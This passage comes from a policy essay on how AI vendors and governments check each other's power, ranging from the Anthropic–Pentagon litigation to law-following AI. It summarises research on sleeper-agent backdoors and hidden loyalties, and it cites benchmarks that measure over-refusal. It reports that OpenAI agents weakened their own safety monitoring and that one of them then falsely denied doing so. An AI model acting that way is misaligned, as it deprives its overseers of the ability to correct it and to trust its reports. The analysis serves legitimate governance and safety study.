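The department had also worried because an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Media reports that Anthropic put before the court identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

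Two courts reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing them in public. The law in her case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend a parallel designation under a 2018 law, and upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that a good motive made no difference.

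The Washington judges also considered future versions of Claude, whose behaviour Anthropic shapes. The majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is compatible with the finding that Anthropic could not interfere with an operation already under way, since the majority's point concerns the company's influence over what the department would be using a year later.

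On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Lin's ruling does not entitle Anthropic to a contract, since she accepted that the department could choose any supplier.

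Anthropic's contractual limits were much weaker than the limits it had trained into its models. Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it could not have detected a breach of its terms. A trained limit applies to every request without anyone at the company having to decide. The D.C. Circuit noted that trained limits had stopped government users more than once. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the standard commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

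### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In 2025 Microsoft enforced its terms against a military customer. That August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft had found support for parts of the reporting in its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, without looking at the customer's data.

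Microsoft withdrew the services seven weeks after the first article. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of that article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, so losing Microsoft was probably only an inconvenience. Microsoft continued to provide Israel with other services, including cybersecurity.

Microsoft acted only after journalists discovered what it could not see itself. A vendor that could read all its customers' files could enforce its terms much faster, but it would also have access to the phone calls, tax returns or medical records of millions of people. A contract could instead let an independent auditor inspect how the government uses the system and report only whether the government has broken the terms. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to accept such an audit, but a housing agency might.

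### When the vendor's own government gives the order

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. AP reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected, but said it had been in touch with the court throughout and had never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. The case is nonetheless often cited as proof that Washington can disable an international institution.

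If that is right, everyone else at the court kept working, but the one official who lost an account was the prosecutor. Sanctions on the whole court would have put Microsoft in a much harder position. That autumn, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the ICC would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed for the German public sector.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic disabled the models for all customers, including Americans, whom the directive did not cover. Anthropic may have had no reliable way to check each user's nationality.

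Two weeks later the government let some "trusted" American organizations use Mythos 5 again, as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return on 1 July.

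Suppose a housing agency outside the United States had been using one of these models to decide 2,000 new claims each working day. It would have lost the model for 12 full working days, during which 24,000 claims would have arrived. If it had kept 20 caseworkers who could each decide 25 claims a day, they would have handled 6,000, leaving 18,000 tenants waiting. Existing tenants would still have received their money, because ordinary software makes the payments. When the model returned, it could have cleared the backlog quickly. Under a permanent ban, the queue would have kept growing by 1,500 claims a day until the agency found another model or more staff.

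Few agencies could have come to depend on models that new, and the directive did not cover Anthropic's older models, so a prepared agency could have switched to one of those. But the contract would not have protected anyone, because a company cannot lawfully promise to ignore its own government's orders. A foreign agency also has no say in when the order ends, and in June some American users had priority.

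The reported reason for the controls was national security. There is no sign that Washington wanted to put pressure on any particular country's public services, though it could do so in future. A government whose tax office, border force and benefits agency all depend on American models would have to consider that dependence in any dispute with the United States, even without a threat. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would give foreign customers more warning, but their governments would still have no say in the decisions.

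### One model in many agencies

A model that serves many agencies can also fail in all of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency lines. The failure was obvious because the computers stopped working. If a language model began to misread foreign documents, it would keep producing decisions, and the agencies that used it might not notice that they were all making the same mistake.

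A more troubling possibility is a hidden loyalty, where someone has trained a model to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve its users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider this one of the main ways AI could help a few people seize power. An insider at the vendor would be well placed to attempt it, because training happens before any customer sees the model. A government might use the same model to draft the tax office's audit list, summarize evidence for the appeals office and search for irregularities for the auditor, in which case the agencies that are supposed to correct each other would share the same bias.

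No public evidence shows that a model in government use has a hidden loyalty, but experiments show that one is technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a certain cue appeared, then write insecure code. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers built these models as tests and used simple triggers. A loyalty that worked across many unfamiliar situations without being detected would be much harder to create.

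Inspectors with enough access to a model can sometimes find a hidden goal in it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. An agency that rents a model over the internet has much the same access as the fourth team.

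The Defense Department raised a similar concern by describing Claude as a black box that might contain hidden biases. At the May hearing, two of the Washington judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Replacing Anthropic with a more agreeable company therefore does little about hidden loyalties, since a vendor that accepts every contract term could still have a disloyal employee.

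### Companies as a check on governments

A vendor can protect the public by refusing a government's demand, just as an official can. Anthropic's stated restrictions would have kept its models out of the kind of domestic surveillance that a leader might use against opponents. Like Lebryk at the Treasury, Amodei put his refusal in writing and gave reasons, and the argument became public. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company.

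Hegseth objected that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". This argument is serious because a company's managers answer to its owners, the public cannot vote them out, and they may know little about the operation they are restricting. According to Lawfare, the government also feared that undisclosed guardrails reflecting a company's private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians.

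The concern about vendor control applies more to some restrictions than to others. If a contract states a limit before work begins, the government can negotiate or go elsewhere. But a company makes policy in secret if it trains a model to work badly on tasks the company dislikes and doesn't tell the customer. It also matters whether the vendor is withholding its help or making decisions in the government's place. A vendor that declines to build a surveillance system leaves the decision about surveillance with the government, whereas quietly adjusting which claims are flagged as suspicious lets the vendor decide who gets paid.

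Refusal is also a weak check when other vendors are willing to do the work. Competition protects a government from a domineering vendor, but it makes a scrupulous one easier to replace. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If each vendor has a 70 per cent chance of refusing an improper request, a government with one supplier has a 30 per cent chance of getting what it wants. With five suppliers that decide independently, that chance rises to about 83 per cent.

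The September ruling may weaken this check further. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to either agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat, Bot Mutiny reports. A company with large government contracts would probably agree. Vendors may still be useful for exposing a demand, since legislators can learn from a public dispute what the government is asking for. The limits would be more legitimate, and harder to bargain away, if a legislature wrote them into law for every supplier.

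### What the remedies cost

Governments can reduce a vendor's power by using several suppliers. This also makes a fault in every agency at once much less likely, though it makes a fault in some agencies more likely. Suppose 20 agencies all use one model, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious hidden fault. If they instead split evenly among four models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of such a fault, the chance that some agencies have a faulty model rises to about 4 per cent, but the chance that all 20 do falls from 1 per cent to one in 100 million.

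Real models are less independent than that. Companies train them on much of the same text, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of tests. An American export ban could also cut off four American suppliers at once. A government with only two suppliers could still gain a lot by having the auditor and the appeals office use a different model from the agencies they check.

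The main drawback is the extra testing. The housing agency would have to adapt its prompts to each model and check every new version of both. It would also need to routinely send some real claims, perhaps one in ten, to the second model. Otherwise it could discover during an emergency that its substitute does not work. The two models might also give different answers to tenants with similar claims, and the agency would have to find and correct these inconsistencies.

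Open-weight models give an agency more independence from vendors. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so the agency can run its own copy indefinitely. Nobody can switch that copy off remotely or change it without the agency's help, and the tenants' data can stay on the agency's computers. But the agency must pay for hardware and skilled staff, and it usually gets a somewhat weaker model than the best commercial ones. A model with published weights can still have a hidden loyalty, although outside researchers can at least look for one. An agency that controls the weights can also retrain the model to drop its refusals, so the vendor loses the power to obstruct bad orders as well as good ones.

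A government can get some of the same protection by hosting a commercial model itself. This worked in the Defense Department's arrangement with Anthropic, where the company could not reach the deployed copy. The arrangement also lets the department's own administrators halt or replace the model. However, each improvement requires a new installation and another round of tests. Putting these off saves a department money but leaves it with an older model.

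Under an escrow arrangement, a third party keeps a copy of the software and releases it to the customer if the vendor stops supplying it. In April 2025, Microsoft made a similar promise to European customers. It said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if a court ever required it to suspend its services in Europe, and that it would fight any such order in court. Escrow costs little in normal times, but a copy is useful only to someone with the computers and staff to run it, and an agency would have to rehearse running it. Vendors will also worry that each extra copy of a valuable model makes theft more likely.

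The hardest part of an escrow contract is deciding when the third party should release its copy of the model. Bankruptcy is an easy case. If a foreign government's order also triggers release, the third party must be somewhere that government cannot reach. If the third party must also release the copy when the vendor withdraws service over a breach of its terms, a government could break the terms and still keep the model. The contract could prevent this by requiring an independent court to decide whether the breach was real before the third party releases the copy, and by requiring the vendor to continue essential services, such as benefit payments, in the meantime.

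## Whether AI agents can be bound to the law and not only to their commanders

A government that runs its own copy of a model can remove the refusals the vendor built in. Some legal scholars want refusals to be based on the law instead, so that a government's AI agent would refuse an unlawful order no matter who gave it. If that worked, it would address much of the concern about losing staff who might resist such orders. The agents could refuse in every office at once, apply statutes more evenly than people do and record each step.

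### What a law-following agent would check

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents able to do computer-based tasks as well as human experts should refuse to act illegally, even when doing so would serve their principal, the person or body they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique, explains that the proposal builds on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents, such as employees, keep their own duty to obey the law. O'Keefe told Lawfare that he calls the alternative, a perfectly loyal agent willing to break the law, an "AI henchman".

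Suppose the housing minister tells the agency's AI agent to suspend payments to 3,000 tenants who joined a protest. Before acting, a law-following agent would have to check whether a statute allows the agency to suspend payments for this reason, whether another law protects tenants who protest, whether the tenants must get a hearing first, and whether a court has ruled on the question. In this example, no statute allows the suspension, so the agent should not carry out the order.

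The same checks would miss a minister who has the software look for missing documents only in opposition districts, because each suspension would be lawful by itself. The agent would have to see the whole instruction and compare it with how the agency treats everyone else to catch that. An official could keep any one agent from seeing the whole instruction by splitting it among several.

LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* points out that law has several advantages over ethics as a constraint on AI agents: it comes from a small set of authoritative sources, is usually more precise than morality, and has established ways of settling disputes about its meaning. Using law also partly addresses Defense Secretary Hegseth's complaint about unelected technology executives, since legislators and judges would set the limits.

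But the law has gaps where AI is concerned. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions that are harmless when a person takes them become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. A caseworker does little damage by reading one tenant's public posts, but an agent that reads a million tenants' posts is running a surveillance programme. A legislature full of loyalists could also make the minister's order lawful. The agent would then carry it out, whereas some caseworkers might still refuse out of conscience.

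Human officials also have personal reasons to obey the law. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) note in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda, that US federal employees have legal protection if they refuse to break the law and may face prosecution under a later president if they break it. An AI agent lacks these reasons because it has no job to lose and cannot be imprisoned. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter expect developers to optimize government agents for obedience unless the law requires something else. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any power.

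### Whose reading of the law

Leaders who break the law usually say that it allows what they want, so an agent that checks legality needs a source other than their word.

| Source of the reading | Advantage | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reading of statutes and cases | Available at once for any order | Whoever trains and instructs the model |
| The agency's lawyers | They know the scheme well | The minister, who can often replace them or ask others |
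| The executive's central legal office | One answer for every agency | The president or prime minister |
| Court rulings | Usually independent of the executive | Judges, but only after somebody sues |

In the United States, executive agencies normally treat the opinions of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel as binding, and the president chooses its head. In 2002 the office advised that interrogation methods widely condemned as torture were lawful, and it later withdrew the advice. An AI agent that followed the office's opinions would have treated the methods as lawful until the withdrawal. In a Lawfare article, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether the office needs reform so that it cannot approve harmful uses of AI through biased opinions. They also list the growing use of its opinions to shield legally doubtful actions among the current strains on checks and balances.

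An agent that relied on its own reading of the law would take the power of interpretation away from the president, but would give much of it to the company that trained the model. A more defensible design would have the agent follow the official reading unless a court had rejected it, and send any order it considered unlawful to lawyers outside the ministry.

Court orders could also take effect much faster if government AI complied with them automatically. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether developers could build such AI. ICE was still using its 2017 detention tool months after a judge ordered the New York office to return to its earlier practice. Software that complied automatically could have changed its advice the same day, though that would have mattered only if officers followed it.

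Unclear law is harder to handle. Suppose officials give the housing agency's agents 1,000 orders a year, ten of them unlawful. The agents recognize nine of the ten, but also wrongly object to 5 per cent of the lawful orders, or about 50. If every objection blocked an order, about 50 lawful orders would be blocked along with the nine unlawful ones, and voters could fairly complain. If an objection only triggered a review by an independent lawyer, there would be about 59 reviews a year and some delay.

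The harm from the delay depends on the order. Waiting two days to suspend someone's rent money does little harm, but waiting two days to pay flood victims may do a lot. An agent could therefore pause when unsure about taking something away, and go ahead when unsure about an urgent payment. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step" and say it leaves many important questions unanswered.

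### Whether today's models refuse

Few tests show how models respond to improper government orders, and none of those below involved giving an unlawful instruction to an agent working in a real agency.

The most relevant evaluation is Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval*, which tested five leading models on 138 scenarios in March 2026. The scenarios drew on the methods of historical authoritarian governments, and the requests came at six levels of difficulty, from plain to well disguised. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent.

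At the hardest level, Hall asked for a routine change to software with an obviously repressive purpose, such as fixing a bug in a social-credit database. All five models did almost everything he asked. This result matters most for government, because an improper order to an agent would probably look like maintenance, such as editing one number to lower a fraud cutoff from 90 to 80.

Language models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgement. Newer models may also do better, as Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now trains and evaluates its models on the test and that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on it. A good score means less once a developer has trained on the test, and the newsletter calls for new scenarios that developers cannot see in advance.

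Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models in *PowerBench*, using 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. On average, the models refused 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from another party. They refused 13.8 per cent when the loser was an individual and 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society. They also refused requests set in government more often than average.

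But the models refused 20.3 per cent of control requests that shifted nobody's power, so a model's refusals may reflect general caution. None of the requests involved illegal means, so helping was not necessarily wrong. Each test was a single message to a model with no tools and its reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check of eight models, refusals were less common with reasoning switched on.

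The odds of refusing a power grab roughly doubled when the requester said it was an AI agent. That could add a check inside an automated agency where agents pass work to each other, although Martorell and colleagues observe that it also gives agents a reason to pose as humans.

Refusals can also protect the people in power. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) report that models refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical political requests set in different countries. The Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They were especially likely to refuse to help people organize, even for peaceful rallies in support of the government.

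The pattern may extend beyond China. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* found that models refused 34 per cent of requests for politically critical material about countries that punish criticism of the authorities, compared with 14 per cent for countries that do not. Such a model might refuse to draft a tenant's protest leaflet but help a minister identify the person who wrote it.

Asking models about their political attitudes reveals little about whether they can be bound to the law. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models and found that they agreed with authoritarian statements in questionnaires far more than they expressed such views in realistic tasks.

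Even a model that usually refuses improper orders gives limited protection if an official can keep rewording them. If it refuses any one wording 90 per cent of the time, an official who tries 20 wordings has about an 88 per cent chance of getting one through, assuming the results are independent. A human clerk would remember the earlier attempts and might tell someone, but an agent often starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Sending a copy of every refusal to an office outside the ministry would restore some of the protection a clerk provides, because the official would find it hard to explain so many refusals in a short time.

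### What developers tell their models

In its constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should behave, Anthropic makes almost the same argument as *AI-Enabled Coups*. It wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic itself gives the order. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a version built for a ministry could follow different rules.

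The constitution also tells Claude to rule out, for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because Anthropic does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough. An agent following these rules could do what Johnnie Walters did at the IRS when he locked Nixon's list in his safe, but not what he did the next year, when he gave the list to Congress.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from the business or agency that deploys the model, then instructions from the user. The top-level rules prohibit using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. An agency could not override these rules by instruction, but where they don't apply, its orders would normally prevail over a caseworker's.

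Microsoft published a draft code for its models in September 2026 that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Putting human control first is a sensible protection against an unruly agent, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do when the person in control is breaking the law.

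### Disobedience that does not serve the law

AI agents don't always do as they are told, though the argument about concentrated power often assumes they do. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the agents might just have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

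This kind of disobedience would not have helped anyone on Nixon's list, because no agent objected to an order or protected a third party. In a benefits agency, an agent that switched off its own logging to finish a task sooner would deprive tenants, auditors and courts of evidence they need. A leader could also benefit from the missing logs without having asked for the logging to stop, or blame the agent for something the leader had wanted all along.

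Lawmakers who want agents to refuse unlawful orders therefore need to distinguish refusing an order from resisting removal. An official can decline to sign an order and still hand over the keys to the office. Similarly, an agent can decline to suspend 3,000 tenants, record its reasons and let people switch it off, without hiding anything or blocking its replacement. The minister can then look for another agent or a willing human, but the search takes time and leaves evidence.

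### The scrutable state

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) argues that a fuller record could restrain leaders even if agents never refused anything. Governments hire experts to deal with complicated problems, but courts, legislators and the public cannot understand the experts' work. Judges therefore check whether an agency followed the right procedure, and the procedures accumulate. The US Environmental Protection Agency took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number in an air-quality standard.

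Caputo argues that AI could make government "scrutable", meaning that outsiders could understand its decisions and identify who was responsible for them. A committee's staff could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate, and a claimant could learn which evidence was missing. A second AI system could examine every decision, whereas human auditors now examine only a sample. A court order to fix a program would also change every later case.

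Caputo proposes three legal changes to make this work:

- An agency would keep a dossier on each important AI system, with its purpose, data, test results, vendor restrictions, history of changes and the officials who can authorize them.
- A change that materially altered outcomes would require the agency to update the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effect.
- Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had passed an independent audit, though challengers could still win by proving a specific flaw.

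The rule on material changes would fill much of the gap in current law. A manager who lowered the fraud cutoff and tripled the number of suspensions would almost certainly cross any sensible threshold. The agency would then have to announce the change, but a government that doesn't mind bad publicity could still make it.

Schmitz and Bryson point out that digital systems are not guaranteed to produce the records needed for accountability, or to prevent anyone from altering them later. Caputo acknowledges that a model can write a convincing explanation unrelated to its real reasons, and he would test explanations against how the system treats similar cases. He also accepts that the dossier will only add paperwork if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems.

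### How a later government could learn the checks

Caputo's standards could run into the problem Peterson identified, where insiders learn what will pass. Suppose an automated legal check either passes or flags each proposed action, and a new government wants to use a regulator against its political opponents. An official can submit an action and, each time the check flags it, change the justification and try again until something passes.

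In Peterson's model, the risk depends on the number of attempts. Let *r* be the chance that one draft passes the check and does serious harm, *s* the chance that it stays in force long enough to matter, and *n* the number of attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − *rs*)^*n*. Standardization raises *r* but makes open abuse less likely to succeed.

The table uses invented numbers. In the first three rows, officials try 20 drafts at each of 50 decision points, and half of the harmful drafts that pass stay in force. In the last row, they can try only five drafts at each point, and faster appeals halve the share that stays in force.

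| Standardization of the checks | Open abuse succeeds | One draft passes and does harm | Hidden abuse succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 60% | 0.05% | 22% | 69% |
| Moderate | 20% | 0.1% | 39% | 51% |
| Heavy | 10% | 0.2% | 63% | 67% |
| Heavy, with fewer attempts and faster appeals | 10% | 0.2% | 12% | 21% |

Moving from little to moderate standardization makes the state safer, but moving from moderate to heavy undoes most of the gain. The last row shows why Peterson does not recommend abandoning standards. Quick remedies and limits on attempts improve safety far more than loose or strict criteria alone.

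Peterson concedes that clearer rules might shrink the grey area enough to remove the problem. But a law-following agent has the same weakness as any other stable check, because an official can try different descriptions of an order to find one the agent accepts.

Peterson and Caputo can largely be reconciled. In Peterson's model, making decisions visible to overseers always reduces the risk, while making the criteria more predictable for insiders increases it. Caputo's dossier does both. A government could keep most of the dossier's benefit by giving auditors the full history of every submission, including failed drafts, while allowing officials only a few tries before a person outside the agency looks at the case.

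It would be best to build in such limits from the start. Peterson expects that a government under pressure to save money will expand automation faster than it builds protections, and that later governments will repair only part of the damage because rebuilding a system that already pays people is expensive.

### Who could remove each safeguard

Every safeguard depends on somebody who could take it away.

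| Safeguard | What it could do about an unlawful order | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Stop the order in every office | The agency, by retraining or replacing the model; the vendor |
| Approval by a separate office | Stop a minister who acts alone | Anyone who can dismiss the heads of both offices |
| Published instructions | Let outsiders object early | The agency, unless a statute requires publication |
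| Records held by a court or auditor | Keep evidence that the agency cannot edit | The legislature; in practice, an agency that stops sending them |
| Access for legislators | Alert the opposition | The majority; an executive that claims secrecy |
| Staff who can halt the system | Stop the harm at once | Their superiors, by dismissing them or cancelling their access |

In the United States, several of these safeguards have recently become easier to remove. Caputo recounts that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could no longer protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Requiring a separate executive agency to approve software changes is therefore a weaker protection than it once would have been. A February 2026 rule also created a class of career employees whom the government can dismiss at will, which could include people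 with the authority to halt an AI system. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter note the mass firings of inspectors general, the internal watchdogs who might otherwise hold the records.

An auditor who answers to the legislature is harder to remove. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can end it early. Caputo suggests this office could audit government AI but says it would need more technical staff.

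O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether agents could send real-time updates to congressional committees, answer subpoenas automatically or report abuses themselves. Such reports would reach Congress even if every official stayed silent, partly replacing leaks. Members of both parties would have to receive them, since a majority loyal to the president could otherwise suppress them. Some of the information would be secret, and an agent that sends it automatically is an attractive target for spies. One alternative on the agenda is an auditing AI that checks the government's agents without revealing sensitive material.

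Congress could pass a statute barring agencies from buying AI agents that don't meet these requirements. A president can withdraw a White House memo unilaterally but needs Congress to repeal a statute. In a parliamentary system, a statute gives less protection because the government normally controls the majority in parliament, so a constitutional rule or an independent court matters more.

A determined government with enough support can eventually remove almost any safeguard, so designers should make sure that others notice when it does. If an agency's servers copy every instruction to an outside auditor once an hour, the auditor will know within an hour if the copies stop. If suspensions lapse after a week unless a second office confirms them, a minister who abolishes that office can't keep the suspensions in force. If several people in different institutions can pause the system, a minister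 who wants to prevent a pause has to cancel all their access at once, and at least one of them would probably report it.
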